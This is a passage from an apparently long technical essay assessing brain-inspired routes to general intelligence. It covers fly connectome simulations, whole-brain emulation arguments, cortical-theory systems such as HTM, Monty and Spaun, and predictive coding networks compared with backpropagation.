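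The brain controls much less of this than the video suggests. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon used a handful of them to set the speed, steer, and start grooming or feeding, and its engineers manually set how strongly each should affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company describes the visual signals as somewhat "decorative", because they hardly affect what the fly does. Its account gives no score for how closely the virtual fly's behaviour or neural activity matches a real one's. Shiu said the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly", as quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

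Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model connected to it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of a worm's nervous system, with 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons. The simulation received signals from the fly's body, and an additional artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The fly learned to walk realistically, even though a worm has no legs and its wiring can't contain instructions for using them.

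The experiment worked because the trained network could do nearly all the work of walking. Suppose the body's sensory signals s produce activity r in the brain model, and a controller C turns that activity into muscle commands:

s → r → C(r)

Training changes C until the body walks well. As long as r contains enough information about the position and movement of the legs, C can learn to use it, whether r comes from a fly, a worm or a randomly wired network. Good walking therefore shows that the controller's training worked, but gives almost no information about the brain model. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that a random network might have made Eon's fly walk too.

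This criticism doesn't apply to the original feeding experiments. Shiu and colleagues read the activity of MN9 directly, without training a controller to interpret it, and the result disappeared when they shuffled the wiring. Anyone who claims that a brain model drives a virtual body should run the same shuffled-wiring control. They could also silence particular neurons and check whether the virtual animal fails in the same way as a real one with those neurons silenced.

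The release of the male fly's map in September 2026 let many more people try building models from it. Within days, people had posted videos of simulated fly brains playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a complete loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had been trained on a single song, made little use of its visual input and couldn't play any other song. In several projects, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the fly's wiring was irrelevant.

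The male map makes a better experiment possible because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. At the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that connects a virtual body to a map of the nerve cord. Xu (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. They then used machine learning, as they had for the visual system, to predict how the circuits coordinate movement.

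When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that of living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn. This evidence is more persuasive than realistic walking alone because it compares the model's neural activity with the animal's. But Xu's report gives no accuracy score, and other scientists were still waiting for the team to release the model.

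### Brains that cannot learn

These fly models don't learn from experience as a fly does. The connections in Shiu and colleagues' model never change, those in the visual model are fixed after training, and Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly largely lacks plasticity and learning. The models are at or near the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' plasticity scale, which runs from completely static networks to brains whose connections grow and disappear as they do in life.

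A static copy of a human brain might be quite capable. It would have the knowledge the person had when scanned, and it could keep a problem in mind for as long as the relevant neurons stayed active. Language models also usually have fixed connections during use, but they can look back at the exact text of a long conversation, whereas a person needs plasticity to remember what happened an hour ago. A static human copy would therefore be like a patient with severe amnesia. It could answer many questions in its old field but couldn't learn a new job over several weeks, so it would probably fail the part of general intelligence that involves unfamiliar work.

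The lack of plasticity is a more basic problem for neuroscience-inspired AI. An engineer hoping to build general intelligence would want the rules by which a brain learns, rather than what a fly knows, and a model with fixed connections doesn't contain those rules. The researchers used backpropagation to find the right values for the visual model, but this doesn't show how a fly learns.

The success with flies may also not transfer to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that much of what they do follows from their wiring. Learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex, so it is easier to predict a feeding reflex from a wiring map than to predict what a mouse has learned about its surroundings, let alone what a person knows about law or chemistry.

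### Can you copy a brain without understanding it?

Sandberg and Bostrom held in their 2008 roadmap that one could emulate a brain from an inventory of its parts, without knowing what its circuits were for. Hanson defended a similar view in *The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears already work on this principle, since they only need to reproduce the signals that a real ear sends. If scientists can learn how each kind of brain cell transforms its signals, then in his view they can model the cells, connect them correctly and reproduce the whole brain's behaviour.

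Hanson expected scientists to understand brain cells this well "within a millennium at the most". That may be enough to show emulation is possible, but it is no reason to expect emulation before other kinds of AI.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that copying a brain will fail without reverse engineering, which means working out what each part does and how. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he agrees that mapping a human brain is the first step and may be the slowest and most expensive, but he disagrees about what comes next.

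One of his examples is breastfeeding. While a baby mammal suckles, certain neurons in its mother's hypothalamus fire together in a short burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. But neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons, so someone working from a wiring map would expect them to fire independently, and a mother simulated from that map would release no milk.

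Gareth Leng and other researchers spent decades finding out what synchronised the cells. A computer model published in 2008 reproduced the bursts. In it, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread to neighbouring cells. Byrnes points out that a programmer who knew the purpose of the circuit could replace all this with a simple rule that releases a pulse every few minutes when the baby suckles. Somebody copying the cells without knowing their purpose would first have to discover the whole mechanism, and might not notice that the bursts were missing.

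Another example is learning over long gaps. An animal that tastes something new and becomes ill a few hours later will avoid that taste in future. It won't learn to avoid it if the illness comes within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum suggests how this works. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, and nausea signals presumably interact with them.

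Suppose an experimenter measures how such a neuron responds to its inputs by recording ten seconds of activity each time. The neuron might respond differently to the same nausea signal depending on whether the animal tasted something new four hours earlier. In the recordings, identical inputs would appear to produce different results at random. The experimenter could fix this by including the chemical state in the model, but only after discovering that it existed.

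Byrnes's other examples include synapses that join three neurons, and receptors that can change almost anything about a cell over almost any length of time. A supporter of copying can reply that all eight examples just add to what researchers have to measure. Researchers would need to measure neuropeptides and slow chemical changes as well as synapses, but still wouldn't need to know what any circuit was for.

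The strength of this reply depends partly on how many kinds of parts there are. If brains build many different circuits from a few standard components, copying looks attractive because researchers would have to study only the components. Byrnes suspects there are about as many kinds of strange component as kinds of circuit, in which case copying saves very little work.

The fly experiments give some support to each side. Shiu and colleagues treated every neuron as identical and still predicted most of a feeding circuit, including the unexpected role of the Ir94e neurons. But when Lappalainen and colleagues merged their 64 cell types into three broad groups, the predictions became as poor as those of networks with random values. Their best results also depended on knowing that the circuit detects motion, although copying was supposed to make such understanding unnecessary.

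It is harder to know when the list of parts is complete. A builder who knows what a circuit should do can tell when the model gets it wrong. A builder without that knowledge needs recordings of the real brain for comparison, as Randi and colleagues had for the worm. Such recordings are possible for a worm's head and increasingly for a fly, but not for every neuron in a mammal. Someone trying to copy a mouse brain in 2015 would therefore have had neither a complete list of parts nor a good way to notice what was missing. Byrnes's alternative would have required understanding the brain deeply, and he expects that this understanding would also let engineers build brain-like AI within a couple of years of the first upload, if not before it.

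A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed avoiding both routes by recording everything a mouse does in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, then training an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network could later learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Nobody would have to model oxytocin receptors, because the training would capture their effects on behaviour. The method resembles distillation, in which AI developers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another.

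Distillation may well produce a convincing mouse, but the sphinx and the backward T4c cells show that very different internal workings can produce nearly the same performance. The result would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it could go wrong in situations the recordings didn't cover. That would be a serious defect in a copy of a particular animal or person, but it matters much less if the goal is only general intelligence, since any internal workings will do if the system can perform the tasks.

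But someone with that aim has little reason to start with a mouse, because text already records how people argue, explain things and solve problems. If emulation researchers had taken this shortcut to general intelligence, they would probably have built language models too.

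## Tests of systems built on theories of the cortex

Engineers who build on a theory of the cortex need to know the cortex's general method of learning, assuming it has one. A few small groups have turned such theories into working programs, which have done well on narrow tests. None has come close to general intelligence, either because the designs can't be scaled up or because nobody has seriously tried.

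### One module, repeated

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats. He found that neurons directly above and below one another responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, and he called such a group a column. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole cortex consists of copies of one module that all do the same basic computation. The visual cortex would then differ from the auditory cortex mainly because its input comes from the eyes.

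The best evidence for this comes from pieces of cortex that received the wrong input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000) rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Sadato and colleagues (*Activation of the primary visual cortex by Braille reading in blind subjects*, 1996) similarly found that people who had lost their sight early in life used their visual cortex to read by touch.

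But the ferrets' rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than a normal visual cortex, so the input doesn't fully determine how the cortex is organized. Areas of the cortex also differ in their cell types. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic and colleagues found that a visual and a frontal area of the mouse cortex shared most types of inhibitory neuron but had largely different types of excitatory neuron. The column's function is also in some doubt. Horton and Adams, in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005), pointed out that some well-known columns in the visual cortex appear in some monkeys but not in others of the same species, with no known effect on the animals' sight.

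One learning rule with different settings in each area would fit all of these findings. An engineer would have to discover both the rule and the settings, which is more work than Mountcastle's proposal suggests but much less than copying a brain. A bigger problem is that the proposal doesn't identify the algorithm. Jeff Hawkins has accepted the proposal for two decades, and the two systems his groups built in that time store completely different things.

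### Predicting taxi rides

Hawkins's company Numenta designed Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) as a model of how a layer of cortex learns sequences. The version in Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. Each input activates only the 40 columns that match it best, about 2% of the total, which makes the code sparse. Two random codes of this kind share less than one active column on average, so the program rarely confuses them.

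The columns represent the current input, and the choice of cells within them represents what came before. Suppose HTM has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same 40 columns in both, but different cells in those columns fire depending on whether the sequence began with A or X, so the program predicts D in the first case and Y in the second. With 32 cells in each of 40 columns, a single letter could in principle have 32^40, or about 10^60, codes for different contexts.

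Each cell has many branches that receive signals from other cells. A cell enters a predicted state if, on any one branch,

number of working synapses from active cells > 15

A predicted cell doesn't fire until the next input activates its column. It then fires before the other cells in the column and silences them. If the column has no predicted cell, all 32 of its cells fire, which marks the input as unexpected. After a correct prediction, the program strengthens the synapses that contributed to it and weakens the others on the same branch. A new synapse starts with a strength of 0.21, gains 0.1 with each success, and takes effect at 0.5, so it needs three successes. All of this happens locally, without backpropagation.

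Cui and colleagues tested HTM by having it predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead, using counts taken every half hour. Its main rival was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step, keeps a running memory and learns by backpropagation. The LSTM had only 20 memory cells. The researchers tuned it by hand but reused HTM's settings from an earlier experiment. HTM and the LSTM were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the other methods in the test.

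The researchers then changed the data from 1 April onwards, cutting weekday morning demand by 20% and raising late-evening demand by 20%. HTM's error returned to normal in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer. HTM learns from each data point as it arrives. The researchers retrained the LSTM every week on past data, much of it from before the change.

Struye and Latré, two researchers in Antwerp with no stake in HTM, repeated the comparison on the same taxi data in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (2020). They tuned the rival networks much more thoroughly and found that these could beat HTM by over 30% while running faster. HTM also needed the time and date of each count to recognise daily and weekly patterns, but the LSTM could find them in the raw numbers. Simple networks without sequence memory did as well as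 the full versions of HTM and the LSTM, or better. Taxi demand is so regular that predicting it hardly requires sequence memory, so the best-known test of HTM was a weak test of its main idea.

Artificial sequences were a better test. Cui and colleagues mixed recurring sequences into a stream of random symbols, and HTM learned to predict the endings perfectly in a single pass, without storing or replaying old data. It kept working when they deleted 30% of its cells. But its accuracy fell to about 50% when they replaced a symbol inside each sequence with a random one, because it lost the context.

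Numenta's researchers came closest to testing language with a small artificial grammar, on which HTM scored 98.4% and the LSTM 100%. They explained that HTM approximated the grammar by memorising example sentences. Relying on memorised sentences would be a serious weakness in a language learner, since most sentences people read are new to them. The researchers had not tried HTM on speech or video.

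### Reading distorted letters

Dileep George, who had left Numenta to start Vicarious, chose the visual problem of reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep automated programs out. They are hard for software because letters can be bent, overlapped and crowded in countless ways that people can still read. In WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), George called them a natural test of whether a system can work like the brain.

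Vicarious's Recursive Cortical Network is a generative model, meaning it describes how letters produce an image. Small edges form contours, contours form letters, and a separate part of the model describes the surfaces between the contours. Each piece of a contour can shift a little, but links between neighbouring pieces make them shift together, so a letter can bend without its outline breaking. To read an image, the program searches for the letters that best explain it. The designers took these features from studies of the visual cortex. They called the features "scaffolding" that evolution had given the brain and that a program should therefore have from the start.

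According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A model tuned to a single style reached up to 90%. Website owners consider a CAPTCHA useless once a program can solve 1%. These figures are for whole strings, so if a string has eight letters and the errors are independent, a model must get about 95% of letters right to solve two thirds of strings.

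The CAPTCHA system's most impressive result is how few training examples it needed. HotHardware's *AI Inspired By Human Visual Cortex Demolishes Annoying CAPTCHA Prompts* reported five per character, which would be 310 images for all the digits and upper- and lower-case letters. It also reported that comparable neural networks needed 50,000 times as many examples, but published versions of that ratio differ by a factor of ten. Vicarious gave a ratio of 300 for a separate test on text in photographs.

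Deep learning was already ahead on accuracy. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues at Google, had reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA. In October 2017, four months after Google researchers introduced the transformer, Vicarious replied that such networks fail when the spacing between letters changes slightly, while its own model still works. The company also warned readers not to mistake deep learning's narrow successes for progress towards general intelligence.

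### Recognising objects by moving over them

Monty is Hawkins's more recent attempt, from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) described the design, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested it. Monty is based on the theory that every cortical column learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. Monty's equivalent of a column is a learning module.

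The module receives information from one small patch of an object's surface at a time. For each patch, it stores the location, the direction and curvature of the surface, and the colour. It stores these in a reference frame, a set of three-dimensional coordinates attached to the object, so the handle of a mug has the same coordinates whichever way up the mug is.

When Monty meets an object it has to identify, it starts with many guesses about which object this is, how it is turned and where the sensor is on it. If the sensor moves by v, a guess that the object has rotation R updates the location to

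x_new = x_old + R⁻¹v

The module then checks whether its stored model has the right kind of surface at x_new. A match adds evidence for the guess, and a surface at the wrong angle counts against it. Monty stops when one guess is far enough ahead of the rest. It can also choose movements that help it decide between guesses. If the two leading guesses are a mug and a soup can, it moves the sensor to where the mug's handle should be.

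Several learning modules can sense different parts of an object and vote. If one module estimates that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, it uses the distance between the sensors to calculate where on the mug its neighbour's sensor should be. The neighbour then gives more weight to its own estimates that match that location. This prevents the modules from identifying the object as a mug when the parts they sense are in the wrong places.

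Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations, and told it which object it was exploring and which way the object faced. These were the results:

| Test | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
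| The same, with every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The orientation errors are only for objects that Monty identified correctly. The test in the last row is difficult because even people struggle to tell many household objects apart by shape alone.

The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, Monty could still recognize nearly all of them, while the transformer kept overwriting what it had learned.

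The project then announced in *Major Milestone Alert* that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers", which goes further than the paper. The transformers had no depth-based model of space to start with, and the researchers didn't give them the altered copies of training images that engineers normally use when data is scarce. They also didn't mix old examples in with the new ones, which is the standard remedy for forgetting. The test shows that Monty learns efficiently, but a robotics engineer would want to see it beat a system designed for the same job.

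Training Monty took 528 million times less computation than training the vision transformer, including the transformer's work on the 14 million images. That comparison is a little unfair, because those images taught the transformer about 21,000 categories, and engineers can reuse that training for many tasks. But it allows us to estimate how small the experiment was. If the transformer needs about 3.5 × 10^10 operations to process one image, and three times as many to learn from it, then 90 passes through the images take

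14 million × 90 × 3 × 3.5 × 10^10 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Dividing by 528 million gives about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP for Monty, not counting the simulator that produced its images. OpenAI used about a trillion times as much compute to train GPT-3.

Monty's 2025 scores still appear to be its main measured results. In January 2026, the team was debating whether to write a paper about models of objects made of other objects (Thousand Brains Project, *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, 2026). Its talks that spring were about scenes with several objects, a new simulator and medical ultrasound. At an earlier public event, people had asked how soon Monty would learn language and why anyone should expect it to scale (Thousand Brains Project, *Meet Monty 2026*, 2025).

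### Spaun and its eight tasks

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada had come closer to abstract thought more than a decade earlier. Eliasmith and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), presented Spaun, a network of 2.5 million spiking point neurons that sees images of digits and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It doesn't depend on Mountcastle's proposal, since the designers gave each of its regions a different job based on what neuroscientists know about the real one. The same network performs eight tasks, and a symbol at the start of each trial shows it which one to do:

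- copying a handwritten digit in the same style
- recognising a digit
- learning which of three choices pays best
- repeating a list in order
- counting on from a number
- answering questions about a list, such as which digit came second
- inferring a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs, and applying it to a new input
- completing a pattern, such as 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55

Spaun represents each idea as a list of 512 numbers, which its neurons encode in their firing. It can combine two such lists into one of the same length, an operation written ⊛. To remember that 4 came first and 7 second, it computes

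memory = (FIRST ⊛ 4) + (SECOND ⊛ 7)

Combining the memory with the inverse of SECOND gives a noisy version of 7. The noise grows as the list gets longer, so Spaun forgets items in the middle of long lists more than those at the ends, as people do.

Spaun recognised 94% of unfamiliar handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. On the pattern problems it scored 88%, close to the 89% that people achieve on similar items from a standard intelligence test. The researchers had adjusted Spaun's score upwards because it had to draw its answer, whereas people choose one of eight. In 2012, no other brain model of that size could do such varied tasks.

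Spaun's designers had built in most of its ability. They calculated nearly all the connections in advance so that each group of neurons would compute a function they had chosen. Only one of the eight tasks, the one about payoffs, changed any connections, and Spaun couldn't have learned a ninth task. Each simulated second took a couple of hours to compute, but a faster computer would only have given the same answers sooner. A 2018 version had 6.6 million neurons and could follow some simple instructions, mostly because Eliasmith's student Xuan Choo had designed new parts for it.

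### Why the successes were small

The three systems that did well with little data had a lot of structure built in. Monty doesn't need to see a mug from every angle because its programmers wrote the geometry of rotation into it, and the Recursive Cortical Network has a built-in assumption that letters have outlines. Where such assumptions are true, they greatly reduce the number of examples a system needs. They don't help a program learn chemistry or law, where nobody knows what to build in. A language model has to learn almost everything from data, which makes it expensive to train but lets the same design learn nearly any subject that people write about.

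HTM and Monty can keep learning without forgetting because they put new knowledge in new places. HTM grows synapses on unused branches, and Monty adds points or starts a new reference frame, so the old memories stay intact. A deep network stores everything in the same connections, so new learning can damage old memories, but what it learns about one subject can also improve its performance on another. Monty gets little of this benefit. It stores about 4 million numbers for its 77 objects, or about 50,000 each, and the computation needed to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce this by building objects out of shared parts, but they haven't yet shown that it works.

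Learning quickly from a few examples is also less of an advantage than it was. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn tasks from its prompt, and by 2026 GPT-6 Astra was learning games without instructions in fewer moves than most people need. These models must first be trained on a vast amount of text, but they can then learn many new things quickly, including things quite unlike household objects.

None of the four systems could hold a conversation or read a paragraph, and only Spaun did anything resembling abstract reasoning. They also lacked a record of steady improvement with more computing. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such a record for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When they increased the computation C, the prediction error L fell along a smooth curve,

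L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11%. Curves like this held across several orders of magnitude, which gave OpenAI a good reason to pay for a much larger model. Numenta and Vicarious had nothing like it to show an investor. When Leadholm and colleagues gave Monty more learning modules, it recognised objects in fewer steps, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

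### Poor designs or too little money?

One argument that the designs can't scale is based on how they learn. Backpropagation lets a deep network develop its own intermediate features, because it adjusts each layer to reduce the final error. HTM's rule only links codes that it already has, and Monty's sensors always output the same few properties. According to the theory behind Monty, the brain also uses reference frames for abstract ideas such as democracy or a mathematical proof. But nobody has specified what a location in democracy would be, or how to move from one to another, in enough detail to write the code. More money could fund research on this question, but it wouldn't enable the existing program to answer it.

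Supporters can reply that a sceptic in 1995 could have made much the same criticism of neural networks. For most of the 25 years before deep learning took off, neural networks did well on small problems such as reading handwritten digits, but other methods often beat them on other problems. Thousands of people have since improved deep learning, and the chips, software and tricks they developed all suit backpropagation. A few dozen people at most worked on HTM and Monty. Their programs also depend on looking up scattered items in memory, which graphics chips do badly.

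This reply is convincing about staff but much less so about computing. If Monty's training takes 2.5 × 10^11 operations, a run a million times larger takes 2.5 × 10^17. Even if the program ran so inefficiently that one processor managed only 10^10 useful operations a second, the run would take about 290 processor-days and cost a few thousand dollars at most. The simulator would probably cost more than the learning, but a group this small could still afford a run thousands of times larger than the one it published. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain why there is no scaling curve, though Monty's developers had other reasonable priorities, such as handling more than one object at a time.

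The most useful experiment for Monty would therefore be to train it on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 objects, which public collections of 3D models could now supply, and test it each time on objects it had never seen. It would have to identify something useful about those objects, such as which part is a handle. If its performance kept improving as the training set grew, that would suggest that the design can scale and that Monty has stayed small because of limited funding. If Monty only accumulated more memories and became slower, more funding would not help until someone changed how it learns.

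Text would be a stricter test, and HTM could have taken it in 2015. It is a program for predicting sequences, Struye and Latré mention methods for turning words into its sparse codes, and a standard collection of nearly a billion words had been public since 2013. Experimenters would train versions of HTM and an LSTM at several sizes and fit each one's error to

L = L_min + a·C^(−b)

A high value of a would mean HTM is inefficient, which better chips and more engineers might fix. A value of b close to zero, or an L_min far above the LSTM's, would mean that making HTM larger doesn't help and that the problem is in its design.

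This would have been practical too. At its maximum size, HTM has 65,536 cells with 128 branches each and 128 synapses per branch, or about a billion synapses. Checking every synapse for each of a billion words would take 10^18 operations, or roughly three years on one processor at 10^10 operations a second. With 100 processors, it would take 12 days if the work divided evenly. In 2016, the year after Numenta's researchers first released their taxi results, Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google reported in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* that they had used LSTMs on the same text and cut the best previous perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 51.3 to 30.0. A similar result for HTM, or even a much worse one that improved steadily with size, would have been the strongest argument Numenta could have made for a bigger budget.

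## Tests of systems built on predictive processing

Researchers have built networks based on predictive processing that learn about as well as ordinary deep networks when both are small. The most successful ones learn almost exactly as they would with backpropagation, but they usually need more computation.

### From images to free energy

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below it, and that the lower level sends up only the prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual activity. This could explain why some visual neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the level above can predict the middle of a line from its ends, leaving little error for the neuron to signal.

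Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, extended the idea into a general theory of the brain called the free-energy principle. A brain has to infer the hidden causes x of its sensations o. To do this exactly, it would have to consider every possible cause, so Friston suggests that it uses approximate beliefs q(x) instead. The free energy of these beliefs is

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(x) ‖ p(x|o)]

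The first term is the surprise, which is large when the brain's model gives a low probability to what the brain has just sensed. The second term measures how far the brain's beliefs are from the ideal ones. It is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as the surprise. A brain can reduce its free energy by revising its beliefs (perception), improving its model (learning) or changing what it senses (action).

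*Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) explains that Rao and Ballard's model is a special case of free energy minimisation. Minimising free energy amounts to minimising squared prediction errors if the causes and the noise both follow bell curves and the brain keeps a single best guess instead of a range of beliefs.

The free energy principle leaves most of the engineering to the designer, who still has to decide which causes the model should contain and how they produce sensations. Two programs could therefore both minimise free energy and have almost nothing else in common.

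### One update with numbers

In a predictive coding network, each layer has an activity h and receives a prediction of it from the layer before. The network's energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors over its layers:

F = ½ Σ (h_l − f_l(h_{l−1}, θ_l))²

Here f_l(h_{l−1}, θ_l) is the prediction for layer l, and θ_l are the weights that produce it. To train the network, a program sets the first layer to the input and the last layer to the right answer. It then alternates between two steps. First it keeps the weights fixed and lets the activities of the layers in between settle to values that lower the energy. Then it keeps the activities fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the energy further.

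Consider a network with one hidden unit, an input of 1 and a right answer of 7. The first weight is 1 and the second is 2, so the network initially predicts 1 for the hidden unit and 2 for the output. Its energy is

F = ½(h − 1)² + ½(7 − 2h)²

At the start, h = 1 and the energy is 12.5, all of it from the output error of 5. With a step size of 0.1, settling moves h to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, halving the distance to 3 each time. At h = 3, the hidden error is 2, the output error is 1 and the energy has fallen to 2.5.

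Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at the unit it feeds into, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. This product is 2 × 1 = 2 for the first weight and 1 × 3 = 3 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.02 and 2.03, and the network's next answer is about 2.07, slightly closer to 7.

Backpropagation would leave h at 1 and trace the output error of 5 back through the network. It would change the first weight in proportion to 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 and the second in proportion to 5 × 1 = 5. The two methods therefore differ in which weight they change more.

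Neuroscientists find predictive coding more biologically plausible than backpropagation because each change to a connection depends only on neighbouring errors and activities, whereas in backpropagation it depends on all the layers after that connection.

### The trouble with matching backpropagation

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that this kind of network can approximate backpropagation. They reversed Rao and Ballard's predictions to run from input to output, as in an ordinary classifier. The two methods then agree closely when the right answer is near the network's own. In the example, if the right answer influences the output very weakly and the program scales up the resulting errors to compensate, the two changes approach 10 and 5.

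*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the result to almost any network that backpropagation can train, including LSTMs. According to a later review, *Predictive Coding* (2021), the match is exact if the predictions stay fixed while the errors settle. In the example, the output error would stay at 5 and the hidden error would grow to 2 × 5 = 10, the number backpropagation uses.

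These results help neuroscientists who want to know how a brain could learn as well as a deep network does. They pose a problem for engineers, because a network that makes the same weight changes as backpropagation will learn the same things from the same data and give the same answers afterwards. When no correct answer is supplied at the output, the activities of a standard predictive coding classifier settle to the values that a single ordinary pass through the network would have produced.

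Settling can make training slower with predictive coding than with backpropagation. Millidge and colleagues estimated that one settling step takes about as much computation as backpropagation's whole backward pass. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) that a small network took almost the same time to train with either method, but a seven-layer network took 54.6 seconds per pass through the training data with predictive coding and 7.6 seconds with backpropagation.

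Deeper networks need more steps because an error moves only one layer per step. In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) reduced this delay by folding the chain of layers onto a grid and adding shortcuts between neighbours. On a grid of 65,536 units, an error can reach every unit in 258 steps instead of 65,535. They have only trained networks of up to 256 units this way, on small pictures of digits and clothes.

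Where the method differs from backpropagation, settling may be worth the computation it requires. In the example, the network first found a better value for the hidden unit and then changed the weights to match it. Researchers call this prospective configuration, and some have linked it to learning from fewer examples and coping better with a continuous stream of data.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) had to give up this feature to match backpropagation. They added a running total of past errors to each layer, and the new method matched backpropagation in networks of up to 128 layers, including deep, narrow ones where ordinary predictive coding did badly. But once the network has fully settled, its activities are back at their original values. In the example, h would return to 1 and the running total would reach 10.

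Predictive coding could also save energy on chips designed for local learning, though nobody yet knows whether it would run efficiently on them.

### Attempts to make the networks deeper

PredNet, an early success, was introduced in 2016 by William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox at Harvard to predict the next frame of a video, including film from a camera on a car. Each layer passed its prediction errors up to the next, as in Rao and Ballard's theory, and the network's predictions were more accurate than a copy of the previous frame. Lotter and colleagues trained it by backpropagation, so its success is evidence for the theory's layout but not for or against its learning rule.

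Pinchetti and colleagues tested predictive coding as a learning rule by comparing several versions of it with backpropagation on standard sets of small photographs. The table shows the highest percentage of images each method classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has 10 categories and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet, predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation |
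|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| 7 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| 9 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| 18 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

Predictive coding performed at least as well as backpropagation in networks with five layers. Adding more layers improved the results of backpropagation but worsened those of predictive coding. This is a serious problem for building general intelligence with predictive coding, because much of deep learning's progress came from larger and deeper networks.

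The main cause seems to be that the error stays near the output. If each step passes a tenth of a layer's error to the layer before, the first signal to arrive ten layers back is a ten-billionth of the original. In one of Pinchetti and colleagues' small networks, the energy in the first hidden layer was about a million times lower than in the last. Larger steps spread the error evenly, but the network classified images much less accurately.

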